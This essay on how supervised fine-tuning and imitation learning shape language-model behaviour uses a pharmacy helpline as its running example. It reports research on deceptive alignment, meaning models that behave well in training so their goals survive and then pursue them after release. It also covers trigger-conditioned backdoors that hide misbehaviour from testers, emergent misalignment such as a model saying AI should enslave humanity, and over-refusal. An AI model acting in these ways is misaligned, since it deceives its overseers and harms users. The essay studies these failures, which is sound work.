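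Sometimes a model must make a mistake to reach the lowest loss, even though the demonstrators made none. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and distinguish it from underspecification because every copy of the model should have the same defect. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. A doctor may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink couldn't reach the lowest loss. But when the system makes the diagnosis itself, no doctor will have marked the lesion beforehand.

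The helpline could have the same problem. Suppose the pharmacists could see each customer's prescriptions when they wrote that ibuprofen was fine, but the demonstrations contain only the question and the reply. The assistant with the lowest loss would reassure customers as often as the pharmacists did, but without the prescriptions it would reassure some who take warfarin. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make it match the pharmacists' rate more closely.

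When the demonstrations are bad enough, fitting them more closely makes a model worse. In most of the cases that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined, models gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions when their loss on harmful training examples was lower. Most of these datasets were deliberately bad, and other language models scored the answers. The team also trained models on real chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers did more damage, but even the upvoted ones made the models behave worse on other topics.

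### The case that imitation is safe

Imitating people does have one large advantage, which is that humans have never caused their own extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue on this basis that an advanced AI trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation, easily distinguished from a human. Since an advanced imitator imitates well, training pushes it towards behaviour that is safe in this respect, and anyone who predicts otherwise needs to explain carefully how it would go wrong.

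David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives one account of how a model that imitates people closely could still fail severely. People choose their actions partly by planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something like a planner, but probably not exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, a person plans only so far ahead, or wants only so much of something, and the model learns the planning without the limit. Such a model might seek resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters, and noted that the errors might be harmless or that developers might be able to rule out planner-like models.

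Cohen and Hutter consider the worry that an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal optimally" because that is often a simpler description than "achieve this goal as a human would". They answer that the imitator has to explain all of its training data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that no one could build a dataset of only optimal actions, since humans can't generally recognise them. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising over the wording of a paper for hours, looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure the paper succeeds. If a small change would turn a wrong explanation of the data into a better one, they expect training to make that change.

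This is a good reply to the idea that an imitator would mistake people for ruthless optimisers, but it is weaker against Krueger's original example. Training corrects a missing limit only if the limit affects behaviour in some demonstration. Otherwise, planners with and without the limit have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours the right one. Cohen and Hutter could fairly respond that a planner without the limit would act differently from the demonstrators on plenty of ordinary tasks, though how often is an empirical question.

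A model could also match the lowest training loss deliberately. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a system with its own goals could behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed, then pursue them after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the goal-seeking part of such an imitator would do nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that predicts humans. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually put those parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

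When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett objected to the basic argument, saying that no human has taken total control because none has been able to. There are no data on what people would do with that much power, so an imitator that had it would be far outside its training distribution. Grilo answered that people usually gain power gradually, that few would want to keep gaining it without limit, and that a good imitator would share these traits. Barnett agreed that imitators were probably safe, but because they were unlikely to become that powerful. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, and an AI could imitate them. That is a reason to choose demonstrators carefully, but it doesn't much weaken an argument about imitating people in general.

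Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is plausible, but it covers only extinction, and only systems that imitate competently. They consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning much more dangerous, and most current assistants go through some reinforcement learning after SFT. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they argue that an ideal imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to assign real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them common.

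An imitator can cause ordinary serious harm with a much smaller error than it would need to take control of humanity, which would require a long series of skilled actions unlike anything in its demonstrations. The toddler could die just because the assistant tells the parent to keep an eye on her and ring back if anything changes. Pharmacists routinely write that to worried parents, so it would pass as a good imitation.

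## What a model does on inputs its demonstrations did not cover

Many different replies to the parent with the chewed patch would leave the assistant's training loss unchanged, but a model is not equally likely to produce each of them. It may fall back on patterns from pretraining, refuse because of a single word, make up a fact, or apply a habit it learned from demonstrations on another subject. Researchers have produced each of the last three failures by changing a model's demonstrations and little else, so we know the demonstrations caused the failures in those experiments.

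### Refusing because of a word

Suppose the helpline's demonstrations include some refusals, for example to people who ask how much of a medicine would kill someone. These requests have a harmful purpose, and most contain a word such as "kill". If the purpose and the word always occur together, a model can fit the data equally well by tying refusal to either one. The difference appears only on requests where one occurs without the other. For example, a model that relies on the word would refuse to tell a parent what kills head lice.

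Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to the way developers write refusals. A typical refusal starts with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four open base models on 1,024 general demonstrations and 256 refusals, and varied which parts of the refusals they kept. They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the following shares of each:

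| Refusals in the training data | Harmless, set 1 | Harmless, set 2 | Harmful, set 1 | Harmful, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Deleting one stock sentence from 256 demonstrations raised the share of harmless requests the model answered in the first set from 39% to 71%. It also made the model slightly less safe, as compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%.

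Kim and Kim also measured how strongly each word of a prompt affected the model's choice of its first token. For the model trained on full refusals, the influence came mainly from a risky-sounding word in 48 of 79 harmless prompts, and from words that carried the prompt's meaning in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, the influence came mainly from words that carried the meaning in 78 of the 79.

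Even a stock sentence that isn't a refusal can make the model refuse harmless requests. When the team put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the first harmless set. When they used 15 different wordings of the refusal instead of one, it answered 55%. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the problem. A fixed opening probably gives the model an easy way to lower its loss, because it only has to predict from the prompt whether to start with those words, and one risky word is usually enough to predict that.

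In a more direct test, the team added the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 refusals whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as photography questions, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in models whose stock sentence was paired with one of the other words, so most of the drop was not specific to "money". Each test had only 50 prompts, so the remaining six-point difference amounts to three prompts. The effect is fairly clear for "shoot" and "steal" and weak for "money".

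Large safety collections are repetitive too. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 4.8% of the two-token sequences in the responses of one widely used safety collection were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of the two, and its rate of false refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mix. A model fine-tuned without safety data should hardly ever refuse harmless requests, so the 63% is suspicious, and the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

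If refusals depend on wording, a model might comply with a harmful request phrased in innocent words. LIMA, the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations, responded unsafely more often when a user's malicious intent was implicit. But the stock refusal sentence doesn't seem to be the cause. Kim and Kim tested a Llama model on four collections of harmful requests, including disguised ones. It complied with an average of 21% after training on full refusals and 20% after training on the reasons alone. Their result explains why assistants refuse harmless requests, such as questions about head lice, better than it explains why they comply with harmful ones.

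### Answering without knowing

Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a model on its pharmacists' replies to customers. A customer asks whether a certain tablet contains lactose, and the pharmacist looks it up and writes that it does. If the base model already links this tablet with lactose, the demonstration teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, the demonstration teaches it to make specific claims about ingredients without any basis. The chain can't solve this problem by hiring more careful pharmacists, because the pharmacist was honest and correct in both cases.

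John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the knowledge already in the network. The blog post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the same failure in terms of probability. If a demonstrator acted on information that the model lacks, a model imitating the demonstrator in effect guesses that information and then acts as if it had observed it.

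In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with questions beyond its knowledge. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For questions the base model handled well, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. For questions it handled badly, they made half the answers B and half C. On new questions that the base model would have found hard, the fine-tuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, which it had learned was the best blind guess for hard questions.

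They then trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. A control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, gave that answer about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones. The pharmacy chain would therefore gain little by adding expressions of doubt to its demonstrations at random. It would have to add them to the questions that its particular base model can't answer.

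Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about facts such as where a town is or who founded a movement. They prompted the base model repeatedly on each question and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

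The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion as it learned them. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the base model had known best when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts scored 98.4%. Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts, which did not reduce accuracy in these experiments.

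For two years, the natural explanation for why fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model hallucinate was that it teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and then tested this explanation. As a small Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew that weren't in the training data peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. Without the new facts, its accuracy ended at 96%.

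They next taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on a million with codes cut it by at most 4. If the harm came from the model learning to answer whether or not it knew, the two kinds should have done equal harm, because the model knew neither. They conclude that new facts mostly overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may start to put Milan there. Penalising the model for departing from its earlier predictions reduced the accuracy loss in the first experiment from about 15 points to 2.

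This is strong evidence about knowledge that a model loses, but Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it never could answer, and on those, Kang and colleagues' results still support the idea that models copy the demonstrated habit of answering. Both effects probably occur, so a demonstration about a new antihistamine might lead the helpline's assistant to invent the ingredients of an obscure one and misremember those of a common one.

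### Facts that appear only once

Language models invent facts even before fine-tuning. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often they must do so, using the same Good–Turing estimate that measures missing mass. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average.

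A calibrated model can't produce only the facts it has seen. Real text also includes facts that the training data lack, and these have a total probability equal to the missing mass, so the model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true. Since there are vastly more false ones, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

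$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \hat{M} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and *n* is the number of documents. If 20% of the facts in a million documents appear once, the last term is 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model would then have to hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time, provided that falsehoods outnumber facts by enough to make the third term negligible. Birthdays don't meet this condition. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is about 0.82 and the lower bound in this example falls below zero.

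*Why Language Models Hallucinate* later extended the result to birthdays and to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". In the paper, Adam Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such guessing survives later training because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses outscores one that doesn't.

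The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, and Kalai and Vempala expect training after pretraining to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the data, such as the titles of well-known books. For the helpline, it implies that the base model will be least reliable about medicines that few documents mention. Customers are also unlikely to ask about these medicines often, so the demonstrations will rarely correct the model's errors about them.

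### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one kind of misconduct can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when the researchers asked it for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humanity.

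*Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper on the effect, includes a control in which the user in the demonstrations asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect didn't appear, so flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on the demonstrated assistant harming someone who trusts it. In another experiment, the models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

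A model trained on demonstrations of bad code can become generally misaligned instead of learning only to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* shows that a model can learn the narrow lesson, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller changes to the parameters. The demonstrations fit both lessons, and training tends to produce the one that is easier to reach. A second possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that fine-tuning partly erases earlier alignment training. This is supported by the fact that harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though much less.

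Few developers, and certainly not the pharmacy chain, would train an assistant on sabotage. The chain's pharmacists could still share a bad habit, such as brushing off questions about side effects, but nobody has shown that such a mild habit would spread in the same way. Harmless demonstrations that weaken a model's refusals are a more realistic worry for a careful developer.

### Harmless answers that weaken refusals

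Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether training a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused also makes it answer requests it ought to refuse. They took ordinary requests with harmless answers and reworded the requests so that a safety-trained model became more likely to refuse them. They then fine-tuned the model on the reworded requests paired with the original answers.

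Training on the reworded demonstrations made the models' replies to harmful requests more harmful. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), a Llama model's replies to one set of harmful requests averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary demonstrations, 2.82 after training on the reworded ones, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones. The order was the same for three models on three tests. An automatic content filter flagged none of the reworded demonstrations. After training on them, the Llama model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before, so someone who used it only for everyday tasks would hardly have noticed the change.

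The damage depended on two conditions. The original model had to refuse many of the training requests, and the requests had to lack any superficial feature that would let the model learn an exception. One comparison used two versions of the data, and the original model refused 94% of the requests in the first and 91% in the second. The first version had such a feature, and after training on it the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. After training on the second version, which had no such feature, the model failed to refuse 69%. The same reliance on surface cues that makes an assistant refuse to discuss head lice limited the damage here. The team ran each condition once, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance variation between runs.

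A few examples of this kind in a large collection probably do little harm. In a set of 1,000 demonstrations, most of the damage appeared only once reworded requests made up more than 70%. The result matters more for a developer who is trying to correct false refusals. If the pharmacy chain collected harmless questions that its assistant wrongly refuses and paired them with good answers, its data would have much the same structure. The chain might see less damage, because two other ways of building such data did less harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it should check that the assistant still refuses the requests it should.

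### Forecasting the effects of a dataset

Developers can make a reasonable start on predicting fabrication before they train a model. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the model's blind guesses followed directly from the answers attached to unfamiliar questions. Kaplan and colleagues measured how similar four kinds of invented place name were to real cities in the base model's internal representations, before any training on those names. The similarities were 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy on real places fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 percentage points respectively, so larger drops went with greater similarity.

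Weakened refusals are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the more likely a model was to refuse the training requests, the more harmful it became after training. But they have no way to measure in advance whether a given dataset has a feature that would limit the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* cites a survey, registered before the results were known, in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

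Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turned the problem into a test with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster must estimate the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase that failure. To get the answers, the team fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to predict the behaviour of stronger models trained on unfamiliar data.

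Leading language models did about as well as chance when simply asked for a forecast. On a test set in which half the cases went wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The team's own system did better. It uses a language model to read samples of the dataset and rate how consistently they push towards a given failure and how broadly they push towards misconduct in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand.

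This system was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case that went wrong and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one that went wrong about 80% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. In the unbalanced test set, about 22% of cases went wrong. If the system's error rate is the same for failures and non-failures, then in 100 of these cases it would raise 39 alarms, 24 of them false, and miss 7 of the 22 failures. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to inspect first, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on for approving one.

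The forecasts are also about multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does in conversation. The team used their system to remove suspect examples from a public collection of chats. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. Because a failure counts only if it shows up across 200 questions, a model that failed on just one of them would pass.

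Zhang and colleagues, who studied how narrow fine-tuning leads to broader misalignment, came closer to forecasting single replies. They found that a model's internal activity while processing a test prompt, recorded before fine-tuning, could partly predict how well aligned its answer to that prompt would be afterwards. But the pharmacy chain would have to think of the chewed patch question before it could use this method to predict the model's answer.

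## How small errors grow over a long task

On a long task, the assistant's own mistakes can also put it in situations that its demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets it process repeat prescriptions. This takes about 100 steps, in which it opens the customer's record, checks the dose and the stock, places an order and writes to the customer. The chain records pharmacists doing the job thousands of times and fine-tunes the assistant on the recordings. One day the assistant opens the record of a different customer with the same name. The pharmacists always opened the right one, so no recording shows anybody spotting the wrong date of birth and going back. The assistant carries on and does every later step for the wrong person.

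### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Standard supervised learning assumes that a model's inputs don't depend on its earlier outputs. In a task with many steps they do, because each action changes what the model sees next. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a network that can see its own previous action may learn to repeat it. Repeating it predicts the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly. But when the network drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes part of its next input, and the car keeps braking.

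Recording more of the same expert behaviour may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game. Adding more laps by a human expert didn't improve it, because the laps were all very similar and it learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes. They also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-perfect planner. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the imitator had no example to follow when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck there. Pomerleau had shifted his camera images sideways to fill the same kind of gap.

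### The quadratic bound

Let *ε* be the probability that the model departs from the expert at any one step, measured in the situations the expert reaches. Let *H*, the horizon, be the number of steps, and suppose that each step is worth one point. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins that step and all the steps after it. The first mistake falls on step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1), and it then costs *H* − *t* + 1 points. The expected loss is therefore

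$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min(H,\ \varepsilon H^2)$$

The sum has *H* terms, each at most *εH*, so the total can't exceed *εH*². It can't exceed *H* either, since there are only *H* points to lose. Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The informal derivation above comes from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

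With an error rate of 0.1%, the assistant has a 90.5% chance of getting through a 100-step prescription without a mistake. The bound allows an average loss of 10 steps. The sum itself comes to 4.9, which is still 49 times the loss if each mistake cost only its own step:

| Steps | Chance of a mistake | Steps lost if each mistake costs one | Steps lost if the first ruins the rest | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
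| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

An error rate that hardly matters in a 10-step task can therefore ruin more than a third of a 1,000-step one.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example of a task in which an imitator's loss grows quadratically. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would do that task perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows that an imitator with a given error rate can fail this badly, but not that behaviour cloning would produce one.

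### What a limited number of recordings can guarantee

Rajaraman and colleagues asked instead how well any learner could do with *N* recordings of the whole task. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step. Behaviour cloning can then copy the expert exactly wherever it has a recording, so it goes wrong only in situations that no recording contains at that step. The probability of meeting one is the missing mass, and with |*S*| possible situations it averages at most about |*S*|/*N*. Using this as the error rate in the quadratic bound gives an expected loss of at most about

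$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

If the prescription software can be in 1,000 situations, the proof guarantees an average loss of at most one step in 100 once the chain has about 4.4 million recordings.

They also proved that without further assumptions, no learner can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds even for a learner that does the task itself and can ask the expert what to do in every situation it reaches. In the task they built for the proof, each situation has one right action, and every other action leads to a dead end where the learner earns nothing more. Many situations each have only a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of coming up at a given step, so *N* recordings miss any one of them about 37% of the time. The learner can only guess what to do in a situation the recordings missed.

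Asking the expert doesn't help in this task. If the learner ignores the advice, it reaches the dead end and learns nothing more during that run, and if it always follows the advice, it only produces another ordinary demonstration.

Most mistakes in the prescription job are easier to recover from than this. For example, if the assistant opens the wrong record, it can close it and open the right one. A few mistakes are almost impossible to recover from, such as handing the wrong medicine to a courier.

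### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Asking the expert does help when mistakes can be undone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which developers train a model on recordings of the expert, then let it attempt the task. The expert labels each situation the model reached, including those that followed its mistakes, with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labeled examples to the training data, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat the process.

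In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the DAgger program covered an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of about 4,250. It learned to free itself from obstacles because it had got stuck against them in earlier rounds and received labels for what to do there.

DAgger's guarantee replaces *εH*² with *uεH*, where *u* is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately. If a pharmacist would need five steps to recover from opening the wrong record, *u* is about 5. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the bound is then half a step rather than ten. If the wrong action leads to a dead end, *u* is as large as *H*, and the two bounds are equal. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its error rate is measured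 in situations that the model reaches, which may be harder than those the expert reaches.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training. Labelling is awkward in driving, where a person must say how they would steer while the model steers the car. Text is easier to label because a pharmacist can read a transcript at their own pace, but each round still takes pharmacists' time.

### When length need not matter

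Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that an imitator's error need not grow with the length of the task, even without an expert to consult. Their result requires the log loss, the loss used in SFT. It also requires that the expert be in the model class, the set of all models that training could return, and that this class not become more complex as the task gets longer. The last condition is plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, steps share no parameters, so learning what to do in a situation at step 7 doesn't help with the same situation at step 8.

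If a model errs on 0.1% of steps and the mistakes are spread evenly, nearly 10% of 100-step runs contain one. If the mistakes are clustered, they could fill 0.1% of runs and leave the rest perfect. The quadratic bound has to allow for an even spread. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs in which the model departs from the expert at all. Log loss suits this approach because its per-step penalties add up to a penalty on the whole run.

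Let *n* be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of models in the class, and *R* the highest total reward for a run. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. The horizon doesn't appear. If every step is worth a point, then *R* equals *H* and the number of points lost can grow in proportion to the length of the task, but the share of the task lost need not grow. Pharmacists don't all work in the same way, and for an expert whose actions vary, the error shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added. Its share of the total still need not grow with length.

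This result shows how error scales, but the pharmacy chain can't use it to decide how many recordings to make. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm is about 11 billion, so the formula gives no guarantee until the chain has about 90 billion recordings.

Foster and colleagues also proved that under these assumptions, no method that queries the expert can beat ordinary behaviour cloning on every task, though such a method can still do better on particular tasks. For example, an expert's opening move may be very hard to copy, while a poor opening is easy to correct on the next move. Behaviour cloning then has to learn the difficult opening, whereas DAgger only has to learn the correction.

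In their experiments, the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. Lengthening the task did not significantly increase error for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did when a language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The expert networks for longer strings were more complex by the team's measure, which suggests that the imitator had more to learn.

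### When the model cannot match the expert

The reassuring result does not hold when no model in the class matches the expert, a problem called misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training with log loss can then select a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even though the class contains a much better one.

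An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pharmacists follow a special routine for controlled drugs in one run out of 1,000, and no available model can learn both routines perfectly. One model copies the ordinary routine perfectly but does very badly on the special one, with a penalty of 5 nats per step there and an average of 0.005 nats per step over all runs. Another model gives the right action a probability of 99.6% at every step of both routines, so its average penalty is 0.004 nats per step.

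SFT would select the model with the lower loss, even though that model is slightly unreliable everywhere. It makes a mistake in 4% of runs on a 10-step task and 33% on a 100-step task, while the other model fails in 0.1% of runs at either length. The loss adds up penalties step by step, so it doesn't distinguish between a few ruined runs and a small flaw in all of them.

Rohatgi and colleagues showed that changing the penalty can't fully solve this. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can produce a model whose error, relative to the best model in the class, grows at least in proportion to length. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method for extracting it is impractical. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can eliminate nearly all of this growth, even for simple models.

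Real language models are closer to the misspecified case. Rohatgi and colleagues name two likely sources of misspecification: a model too small to represent all its training text, and a weak model trained to copy a stronger one. Many current SFT projects train small models on the output of larger ones. A similar problem occurs when human demonstrators use information that the model can't see, as in the ibuprofen example.

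A misspecified language model can still avoid the worst case. A model that writes several pages of coherent text has usually made some odd word choices and recovered. Spencer and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" regime in which the model can't match the expert exactly, but the expert's data at least occasionally include every situation the model will reach. If the model reaches no situation more than *C* times as often as the expert does, the loss from behaviour cloning is at most *uCεH*, which grows in proportion to length if *C* and *u* stay fixed. They suspect that many real problems fall in this regime. Pretraining plausibly gives language models similar coverage of common errors. Web pages contain many examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes, though probably very few that involve the pharmacy's own ordering software.

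### Agents trained on recordings

Compounding errors matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions in software. Developers often train small web-browsing agents on recordings of a stronger model doing tasks. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, first train an agent this way and then adapt the idea behind DAgger. The student agent attempts the training tasks, and a stronger model reads each failed attempt, finds the earliest mistake and rewrites the student's steps from there on.

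DAgger would correct only the student's actions. But a web agent also writes plans and notes that it rereads at later steps, so correcting a wrong click can leave the mistake in the plan or note that caused it. In one of Ishmam and Marino's examples, the agent has to buy several products and report all the confirmation codes. The student's memory entry leaves out the first code, and the teacher's correction adds it.

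On a benchmark of web tasks, the method beat behaviour cloning and other alternatives by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points. Only part of this gain comes from covering the student's mistakes. The teacher also imitates the student's writing style, and training gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is the closest descendant of DAgger in current language models. The student model writes its own answer, and at every token the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method doesn't require a score for the answer. Because the teacher is a program, it can label millions of tokens without the expense that makes DAgger impractical with people.

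In theory, training a student model on text it writes itself should reduce compounding errors, but two comparisons from autumn 2026 found no general advantage. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, and varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Averaged over three reasoning tasks, the best accuracy was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's.

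The direction of the penalty mattered more than who wrote the text. When training mainly penalised the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rated likely, accuracy was between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text. When it mainly penalised the student for giving too much probability to tokens the teacher rated unlikely, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. If compounding errors had been the main obstacle, training on the student's own text should have helped more consistently. It helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

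In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation with SFT on the teacher's solutions, after filtering out those with a wrong final answer. On-policy distillation did clearly worse in one experiment. The student had 2 billion parameters and the teacher had 8 billion, and both could read images. On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, on-policy distillation reached 82.6% accuracy with 300 questions, close to the 84.0% that SFT reached with 3,000.

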